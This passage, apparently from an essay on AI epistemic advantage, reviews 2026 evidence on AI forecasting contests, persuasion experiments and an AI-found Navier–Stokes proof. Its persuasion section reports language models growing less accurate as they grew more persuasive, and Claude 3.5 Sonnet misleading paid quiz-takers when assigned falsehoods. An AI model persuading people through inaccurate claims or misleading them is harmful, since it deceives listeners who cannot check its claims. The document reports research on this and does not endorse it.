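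Failure would also be hard to interpret. Levine and colleagues found that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from machine-read scans of old books as from human transcriptions. Automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far less capable than today's leading models. If such a model didn't find general relativity, it might just be too weak, and there may not be enough text from before 1911 to train a stronger one.

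### Where the designs agree and clash

When researchers compared models from the same company, the newer ones usually did better. Across the tests, models had more trouble recognising that an explanation was wrong than coming up with one. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, agents tended to keep whichever revision best fitted the data they already had. In one case, DeepSeek's model reduced its error on those data by 76%, but its final equations failed completely when the populations started outside the range it had explored. Even a system that produces plenty of ideas therefore benefits from a reliable outside check.

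The findings conflict most clearly on imagination. Bao and colleagues conclude that AI lacks it, while the best agent tested by Ji and colleagues found working explanations for 60% of the hidden systems. Part of the difference is that Ji and colleagues tested newer models. The tasks also differed, because Bao and colleagues judged the models' first suggestions, whereas Ji and colleagues let the agents run experiments and revise their ideas. An agent whose first ideas are dull can still succeed if it can easily test more.

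The designs also differ in what counts as a discovery. ARIA gave credit only for the exact rule, while Ji and colleagues gave credit for accurate predictions. Of the 230 sets of equations that passed their tests, 224 contained different terms from the true ones, and 25 had a different number of hidden quantities. Some of these may be the same law in another form, and others may be good approximations. That distinction would matter to a physicist but may not matter to a firm that uses the equations to run a fish farm.

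One successful explanation can also make the next easier to find. Ji and colleagues gave agents a second system that shared a mechanism with the first. Agents that had found the correct equations for the first system solved the second in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents that had not. Some agents in the first group may simply have been better investigators. But when the second system did not share a mechanism with the first, the two groups did almost equally badly, with 2 successes in 42 attempts and 1 in 64, so the earlier discovery itself probably helped.

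Success in artificial worlds may not carry over to physics. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) considers the possibility that AI systems will find simple laws in simulations and rediscover old theories, but discover nothing comparable about the real world. This might be because the systems have a weakness or because physicists have already found the simple laws that people can test.

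None of these results shows that AI has an epistemic advantage over people. ARIA's report includes no scores for human scientists in its five worlds, and its staff knew the rules before Albert did. The report therefore doesn't show how many of the five chemistry rules a physicist would have found with the same instruments and 24 hours.

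## Forecasting contests between AI and people

Forecasting contests include human scores, which ARIA's simulated worlds lacked. Forecasters also can't look up the answers, because they submit their forecasts before the events happen. A system that does well on hundreds of questions about elections, oil prices and wars must therefore understand something about how the world works, unless it is copying forecasts from someone who does.

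### The Brier score

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a country will restrict wheat exports by June. Her Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. She scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the country restricts exports and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 50%.

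If the true chance is 70% and she states a probability of q, her average score is

0.21 + (q − 0.7)².

If events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, a forecaster does best by stating 70%, which gives her an average Brier score of 0.21. If she says 90%, her average rises to 0.25, the same as if she had said 50%. Even a perfect forecaster can't average less than 0.21 on these questions, because the outcomes are uncertain. If the question is whether the sun will rise tomorrow, everyone scores close to zero. Raw Brier scores therefore can't identify the better forecaster unless both people answered equally hard questions.

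### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

The best-known comparison of AI systems with superforecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events.

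Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used the benchmark's published code and data to explain how the scoring works. ForecastBench measures the difficulty of a market question by the market's squared error on the day forecasts are due, and subtracts that from the forecaster's squared error. Suppose the market says 80%, a forecaster says 90%, and the event happens. The market's error is 0.04 and the forecaster's is 0.01, so her adjusted score is −0.03. A negative score means she did better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them.

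The comparison depends on this adjustment because the superforecasters and the current AI systems have never answered the same questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters gave their forecasts once, in July 2024. Of their market questions, 57 have resolved. On those, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so their adjusted score is about −0.017.

### From a human lead to likely parity

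In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* estimated that language models were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year and might match superforecasters in about a year. A few months later, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds put the remaining gap at 0.017 points in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. They extrapolated that the models would reach parity in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

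Two outside entries tied for second place behind the superforecasters at that point. One came from xAI, which gave a preview of its Grok 4.20 model some search tools and averaged eight forecasts. The other came from the company Cassi AI, whose system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and discards anything irrelevant or outdated. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability. If the forecast for a question from a market differs a lot from the market price, a model reviews the forecast and may change it. This last step improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01 points, more than half the gap to the superforecasters.

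In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters. AI had already matched them on dataset questions in May. A newer version of Cassi's system now also ranked above them on market questions, which often require judgment about unusual events. People had expected this to take longer. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster in a survey published in February thought AI would beat the benchmark's human score by 2028, and the median expert said 2030.

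The institute tested whether each system's overall score was compatible with being as accurate as the superforecasters. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would differ by at least this much, in the direction tested, 41% of the time by chance. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None of these is small enough to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it either. The human forecasts included only 57 resolved market questions, so the test could easily miss a modest difference in either direction.

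The published scores are also easy to misread. The benchmark converts Brier scores into an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. On market questions, the superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 in April but trailed Cassi by 75.6 to 76.6 in August. Dominus points out that the superforecasters' score fell by almost five points although their forecasts had not changed. It fell because the index adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions, and the newer questions were harder.

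### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared steadily improving AI systems with people who answered once, two years earlier, working largely alone. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts as news arrives. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, also from Good Judgment, adds that about eight people answered each question on average, whereas even the company's most basic commercial projects use at least 16.

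Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this dispute, but its objections are reasonable, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. A commenter on the institute's October 2025 post observed that it compared single language models with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. This favours people, because a crowd's median usually beats most of its members. It matters less for Cassi's system, which combines several models.

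The choice of questions may also favor AI systems. Good Judgment argues that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions, on which AI systems have an advantage because they can process a lot of data. Good Judgment's clients, by contrast, ask about new geopolitical risks, for which there is little data.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

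### Copying the market price

Before forecasting, entrants usually see the market price from ten days before the deadline. When the institute showed GPT-4.5 these prices, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and 26 of the 122 were identical to the price. An entrant who copies a good price gets a good score without understanding anything about the question.

Dominus therefore compared 527 entrants with the market. On market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better once Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, some of which would come out significant by chance. Cassi's May 2026 entry and the superforecasters came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. These results deserve some weight because other people had singled out both entrants before the analysis.

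This test is slightly harsh because it uses the price on the day forecasts are due, which is more accurate than the older price in the prompts. But 75% of leaderboard entries would have done at least as well by copying even the older price. The institute's own basic models scored 51.5 on the index without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters also saw the price, and at least some of them used it in their reasoning.

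In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) ran a similar comparison on 400 older ForecastBench questions. The baseline was a formula that used no language model and gave the market price for market questions and the historical frequency of similar events for dataset questions. Murphy's system was the only one of four to beat the formula significantly overall, by 73.3 to 69.9 on the index. Cassi's and Grok's older entries scored slightly higher than the formula, but not significantly. On market questions alone, none of the four was significantly better than the market price.

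For someone who wants to profit from an AI system's forecasts, beating the market matters more than beating superforecasters. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions in which an AI system did about as well as the market but often relied on market prices. Interest-rate markets are hard to beat because so many professionals bet in them, and prices for obscure events are probably easier to beat.

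### Contests on the same questions

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by giving the same new questions to AI systems ("bots") and to a team of ten people with excellent forecasting records ("Pros"). In the spring 2026 contest, the Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

The head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to what happened and p is the probability the Pros gave it. A score of zero is a draw. The scores in the table come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the last column converts them to probabilities.

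| Contest | Bot team's average score against the Pros | If the Pros gave 50% to what happened, the bots gave about |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one in summer 2026 would occur about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

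These results are the best evidence for parity because they don't depend on an adjustment for difficulty or on forecasts from 2024. They also weaken one of Good Judgment's arguments, that Metaculus Pros had won every contest by a large margin. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replies that the Pros aren't superforecasters, a term that is his company's registered trademark. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch invites any leading AI company to compete with Good Judgment's teams on the same questions, and says none has accepted.

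### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting tournament open to any person or AI system. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time. AI systems also took second and fifth place, and people came third and fourth, according to a report in the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan hobbyist, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat the systems of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

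The result was a mild surprise. In July, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. But a Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. Only four of the top ten forecasters in the spring Cup, two people and two bots, were in the top ten partway through the summer Cup. The human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and when hundreds compete, the winner is nearly always both good and lucky. The newsletter Telling the Future, whose author works with the forecasting start-up Preseen, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches. However, Liang's bot was also leading a separate AI-only competition in September, so its win was probably not just luck.

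### Reported trading profits

The most striking evidence that AI forecasters can beat market prices is also the least controlled. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in The Straits Times, reports that Preseen co-founder Theo Summer used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The Hindustan Times called this the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. The start-up FutureSearch had gained about 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio. Alexander met a founder who said his company was beating the stock market by 25%.

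Most of these figures come from people who sell forecasts, and people who lost money with similar systems have little reason to talk about it. If a million people each bet $35 on a coin toss, and the winners kept betting everything they had, about 15 of them would have $2.3 million each after 16 tosses, without any skill. Someone who heard only from those 15 would think they had a remarkable method.

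Luck alone seems unlikely to explain Preseen's result, since its bot also came third in the spring Cup. The growth doesn't require extraordinary foresight either. It amounts to nearly 16 doublings, which Kelly's gambler, with a 60% chance of winning each even-odds bet, would achieve in about 540 bets. But without a full record of the bets, nobody can work out how large the edge was or how much risk Summer took.

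Alexander asked the trader whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, which would give him about $100 billion. The trader said no, because his system had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and other people were starting to use similar systems. Thin markets and imitation limited his profits, as the theory predicts.

Good forecasts don't guarantee good bets. Stair AI (2026) had 56 AI agents bet on the football World Cup and reported that 68% would have ended up with more money if they had sized their bets by their own stated probabilities. In 24% of bets, the agent bet against the outcome its reasoning most supported. Stair AI sells software for monitoring AI systems, so it benefits from such findings, but they illustrate how a system can have knowledge and fail to act on it.

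### Breadth, speed and replay

Telling the Future argues that AI systems generally have worse judgment than people but need it less. Human forecasters often rely on judgment because a proper analysis would take too long. A language model can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

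Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system consulted 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said between 5% and 10%, depending on how she read the question. Nobody will know for years who was right. FutureSearch's forecast took five minutes and cost $8, while a forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, according to the Hindustan Times.

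Developers can also use past events to improve a model's forecasts. They take a model whose training ended before the events, give it only information from before them, and ask it to predict what happened. If the forecast is poor, they change the instructions or the sources and ask again. They can repeat this as often as they like because the model doesn't remember its earlier attempts, whereas a person who already knows who won an election can't practise forecasting it.

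Replays are misleading if later information leaks in. For example, a web page from before the election may have been updated afterwards. Murphy filtered searches by date, used another model to look for leaks, and blocked the sites that held the answers, but an audit still found later information in about 1.5% of the retained results. Developers who test hundreds of variations on the same past questions may also end up with a system that suits only those questions.

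These methods don't all make a large difference. Liang beat better-funded rivals, and adding more systems can worsen results. In the summer contest with the Pros, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten. The bots also make some of the same mistakes as people, such as overconfidence and missing a connection that other forecasters see.

An owner seeking power would nevertheless want breadth. A system that was as accurate as the best human forecasters and could cover thousands of questions a day would have an epistemic advantage over nearly everyone on most of those questions, because no superforecaster has time to study them.

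### Forecasting the effects of actions

The contests barely test whether a forecaster can predict what an action would do. Someone who wants to change what happens needs to know this, while someone who only wants to bet on an event needs just its probability.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if a second happens, while a causal forecast gives the effect on the first event of making the second happen. The two can be quite different. Suppose the harvest fails in 30% of years, and the government bans wheat exports in 80% of those years and 10% of the others. A ban keeps grain at home, so it lowers the chance of a sharp rise in bread prices from 70% to 50% when the harvest fails and from 20% to 10% when it doesn't.

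Bread prices rise sharply in 41% of years with an export ban and 24% of years without one, because most bans happen in bad years. A correct conditional forecast therefore makes bans look harmful. But prices would rise sharply in 22% of years if the government always banned exports, and in 35% if it never did. A minister who mistook the conditional forecast for a causal one would choose the wrong policy.

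In November 2026 Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions, and that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. They expected a better measurement within months.

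One way to make a causal forecast is to ask for many conditional forecasts, holding everything else that matters fixed. In the wheat example, asking about good and bad harvests separately is enough. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but manageable for an AI system. The method works only if the list includes every factor that affects both the action and the outcome, and each forecast is accurate. At least one company already tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

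Researchers can't rerun history to see what a different policy would have done, so the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, play it forward many times to measure the effect, and compare that effect with the AI system's forecast. A system that forecasts well in the game may still fail in a real country, which doesn't run on a known set of rules.

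It is also uncertain whether AI or people make better long-range forecasts. The Cup covers about four months, and most of the ForecastBench questions that have resolved had short horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks people still forecast better over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

Forecasters have a particularly poor record on AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only about a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous math problems with a million-dollar reward, that year. OpenAI has since claimed a proof for the one about the Navier–Stokes equations. A single 5% event proves little, but Alexander notes that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. They usually start from how often similar things happened in the past,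 which is a poor guide when the technology is changing quickly. AI systems that learned the same habit may be bad at predicting what later AI systems can do.

### What this does to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams with simple automated tools. The contests haven't falsified this. On ForecastBench, AI and people are probably tied, and in the Metaculus contests the Pros are still slightly ahead. A single Cup is too small to change that. But the bots went from a heavy defeat to a near draw in about a year, so the prediction looks much less safe than it did in April 2025.

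Nobody has properly tested the condition about tools. The superforecasters' answers on ForecastBench date from 2024, when the available AI systems were much weaker. Top forecasters now use AI for research, so the Pros may have had some help, but the contests don't compare assisted teams with unassisted ones. A fair test would give the same new questions to an AI system, a team of superforecasters, and an equally good team that could use the system. People would still be adding something if the assisted team won, but not if it only matched the system.

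Their underlying argument was that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander considers a 2010 study, co-written by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. This could mean that little was left to predict. Alexander replies that leagues deliberately keep matches close, and that the market's small gain over the model was half as large as the gain from knowing which two teams were playing. He gives AI about a 70% chance of far surpassing the best human forecasters. If scores instead level off near the human level, the main change will be that anyone can buy forecasts of this quality for a few dollars.

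## Persuasion experiments

An accurate forecast is of little use to its owner if the minister who has to act on it doesn't believe it. Persuasion is one of the main ways to convert knowledge into influence, and language models are already good at it. A model could out-persuade people through an epistemic advantage, by having more facts or more information about the listener, or just because it can write quickly for as long as needed.

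### Against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding comparison of human and AI persuaders so far, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, nearly 7,000 people held about 19,000 typed conversations, each with a human persuader or an AI system. In the first three of four experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten British policy positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

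The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and debaters from world championships. The experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and practise, and they could earn £1,000 bonuses. Their opponents were leading language models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

The AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points on average, 6 points more than the debaters, and no individual human persuader did better than the AI systems. Some debaters then got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their own record, and see what the AI would have written at key moments, but they still moved opinion about 4 points less than the AI. Nineteen professional canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers, moved opinion 5.9 points less than the AI.

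The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus listeners donated to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Canvassers are used to talking to people in person, so typing probably made them less persuasive, but this is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

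### Speed or knowledge

The AI systems wrote 294 words per message on average and replied within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested AI systems that had to write about as little and as slowly as the debaters. These limits reduced the systems' persuasive effect by 4.2 points, leaving them about as persuasive as the coached debaters.

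The models' wider knowledge gave them no measurable advantage over well-prepared experts when both argued at the same speed and length. That knowledge might have mattered more on a subject the debaters hadn't had time to research.

The unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed ones. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. They can't tell whether each claim persuades a little, whether a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener, or whether a long list looks like a strong case.

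Speed and knowledge are hard to separate here, because making 37 relevant claims in 15 minutes requires either knowing a lot or inventing things.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

In an earlier and much larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They then used a model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

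Instructing a model to rely on facts and evidence increased its average persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than any other instruction tested. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figure fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Among the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

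This doesn't mean that false claims persuade better. When the researchers told one model to invent its information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that the errors may arise because a model that has to keep producing claims runs out of reliable ones.

Listeners didn't penalise the errors either. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up. The grain trader loses money if her belief about the harvest is wrong, but a persuader faces no similar loss when listeners can't check the claims, so gaining influence this way requires less understanding of the world than trading does.

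Persuasiveness also doesn't follow general capability very closely. In the 2025 experiments, the trend across models implied that training with 100 times as much computing power would add 3.2 points. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, though they are thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. Extra training for persuasion made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A lead in persuasion may therefore be easier for others to match than a lead in science.

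### Knowing the listener

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation increased AI persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and that no method added more than one point. They were testing the common worry that AI systems will use personal data to find the argument that works on each individual. They gave some models the listener's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In some versions, they also used nine facts about the listener, such as age and party, to train the models or choose their replies.

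A model gets information about people from their replies, even without a file on them. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. This could be because the model responded to what people said, but a conversation also has room for more claims. The experiments provide little evidence about systems that store years of a customer's conversations. Such a system might have a record of which of its earlier arguments the customer had accepted, which none of the models in these trials had.

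### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion gives a persuader little power unless the person acts on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, with their own names and email addresses. A persuasive conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

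More information did not explain this. Concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best approaches for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, at 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for the best. Across models and approaches, the effect on opinions had no detectable correlation with the effect on signing. However, with only 15 combinations in one experiment and eight in the other, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected.

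Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Getting a sympathetic person to act may take little more than a timely request and some patience. If so, an organisation that can reach millions of its supporters gains more from persuasive AI than one that only has better arguments.

### When listeners pay for being wrong

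In most of these trials, listeners lost nothing by agreeing. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which listeners had a reason to be careful, because they earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz. A partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, tried to persuade them of the right answer on about half of the questions and the wrong one on the rest. Human partners earned more when they succeeded.

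| Partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the truth | Correct answers when the partner argued for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was better at both helping and misleading. The average across the two columns was about 69% correct for people with Claude as a partner, slightly lower than for people who worked alone. Cheap talk theory would predict roughly this result for advice that is as likely to be hostile as helpful.

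People also became warier. Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. Liu and colleagues found that after people had stayed confident of a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Human persuaders did not lose trust in this way. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than human persuaders overall. It was better than they were at misleading people, but it also lost trust when people caught it arguing for a wrong answer.

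Quiz questions make this kind of learning easy, because people are sometimes sure of an answer. Someone who hears 37 claims about pension policy may never be sure enough about any of them to notice when the persuader is wrong.

### Months later, outside the laboratory

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their listeners again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among these people, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Claude's and the canvassers' effects on donations were no longer detectable after about four and a half months. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but these trials didn't test that.

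The listeners also didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. But such a label is a weak warning, because people can't learn from it that the system has an aim of its own or has misled others before. The quiz results suggest that catching a system misleading them protects people more than knowing it is an AI.

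Each conversation had only one persuader, whereas in an election or a lawsuit the other side can reply. If both sides used equally good systems, their effects might largely cancel out. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the companies that build the systems could then sway the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Neither side would have an epistemic advantage over the other, so the power would come from controlling the supply of AI persuasion.

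Getting people to listen may be a larger obstacle. These experiments paid participants about £12 an hour, and the political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. If a campaign's AI system moves the opinions of people who talk to it by 14 points, but only 1% of voters will talk to it, average opinion moves by 0.14 points. An advertisement that reaches half of voters and moves their opinions by one point shifts the average by 0.5 points, more than three times as much.

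People may also be harder to beat when they speak aloud or already have the listener's trust. The June version of the expert study, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), concluded that AI was a better "conversational persuader" than the most expert people the team could recruit. The November revision limits this claim to text-based conversation and the experts tested. It adds that friends, doctors and experienced negotiators might do better than the study's debaters, who were strangers to their listeners.

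### Narayanan and Kapoor's conditions

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor limited their prediction to contests with trained persuaders and to acts against the listener's own interest. None of these trials tests that prediction directly. The debaters and canvassers were trained, but agreeing with a policy requires no sacrifice, and Narayanan and Kapoor excluded acts like a small gift to charity. The quiz is closer, since the people Claude misled lost money, but they thought they were choosing the answer that would pay, and the human persuaders had no special training.

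The expert study also didn't include the teams with simple tools that they had in mind. It banned pasting, so a debater couldn't prepare a page of facts in advance and send it in a second. After a full adjustment for slow typing, the coached debaters tied with the AI. That would matter in a contest of skill, but people who use AI to win votes or donations won't slow it down to match human typing.

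*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the prediction, citing a 2025 study in which GPT-4, using personal information, won most of its debates with people. It also cites reports linking chatbots to several suicides. The debates were again about opinions, and the suicides, though grave, don't show how chatbots compare with trained human persuaders.

These results weaken the reasoning behind the prediction more than the prediction itself. In typed conversations about policy, the AI systems moved opinion nearly twice as far as experts did, which they could hardly have done if human persuaders were already close to the limit of what any persuader could achieve. There is no obvious reason why that limit should be much closer to human ability when listeners have more to lose, although such listeners may well check more of what they hear. A direct test would require talking people into serious harm,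 which no ethics board would allow, so better evidence may have to come from studying real frauds.

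## Discoveries claimed for AI in 2026 and how far people understand them

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, whereas people who listened to an AI persuader usually couldn't check its claims. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies announced proofs that passed such computer checks before anyone fully understood them. These proofs are the clearest case so far of AI systems finding true claims that no person had established. Whether they give anyone power depends on how soon others can use or learn what the systems found, and on whether the companies publish it.

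### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws of motion to fluids. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions must stay smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Real water can't do this, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize problems. Its rules allow a proof of blowup to use an outside force, such as stirring, as long as the force stays smooth.

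If u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure and ν its viscosity (internal friction), the force is

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∇²u.

You can therefore choose almost any flow and calculate the force that would produce it. If the speed becomes infinite, the terms on the right normally do too, and so does the force. The hard part is finding a flow in which these terms cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

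On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found such a flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inwards, becoming longer, thinner and faster while its total energy stays finite. The company had started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It gave different versions of each problem to different groups of AI agents, which could run programs and message each other. Nearly 100 agents first settled a similar question about fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, showed them that solution, and shared the most useful ideas between groups.

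The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them worked for that long, they would have done about a century of labour in total. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's public prices that the computing cost $6 million to $10 million. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours producing a version in Lean, a proof assistant, which OpenAI released with a 166-page paper.

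The agents had earlier work to build on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed the idea of using the outside force to produce a blowup. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took up their approach about a year earlier. Working with language models, the two proved a blowup for the frictionless equations on 15 August.

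### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress and adopted their method. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's solution follows a similar method, but that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at the company, denied using the pair's prompts, models or proof.

The pair had kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In its announcement, OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen this work before its release, but said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts, including through training, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

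These accounts don't settle the dispute, but OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort. Such a rumour is valuable to a company with the resources to work on almost any problem, because it suggests which ones the company could solve. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. A company that read its customers' drafts could gain an epistemic advantage over them even if its AI were no more intelligent than anyone else's.

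### What mathematicians learned from it

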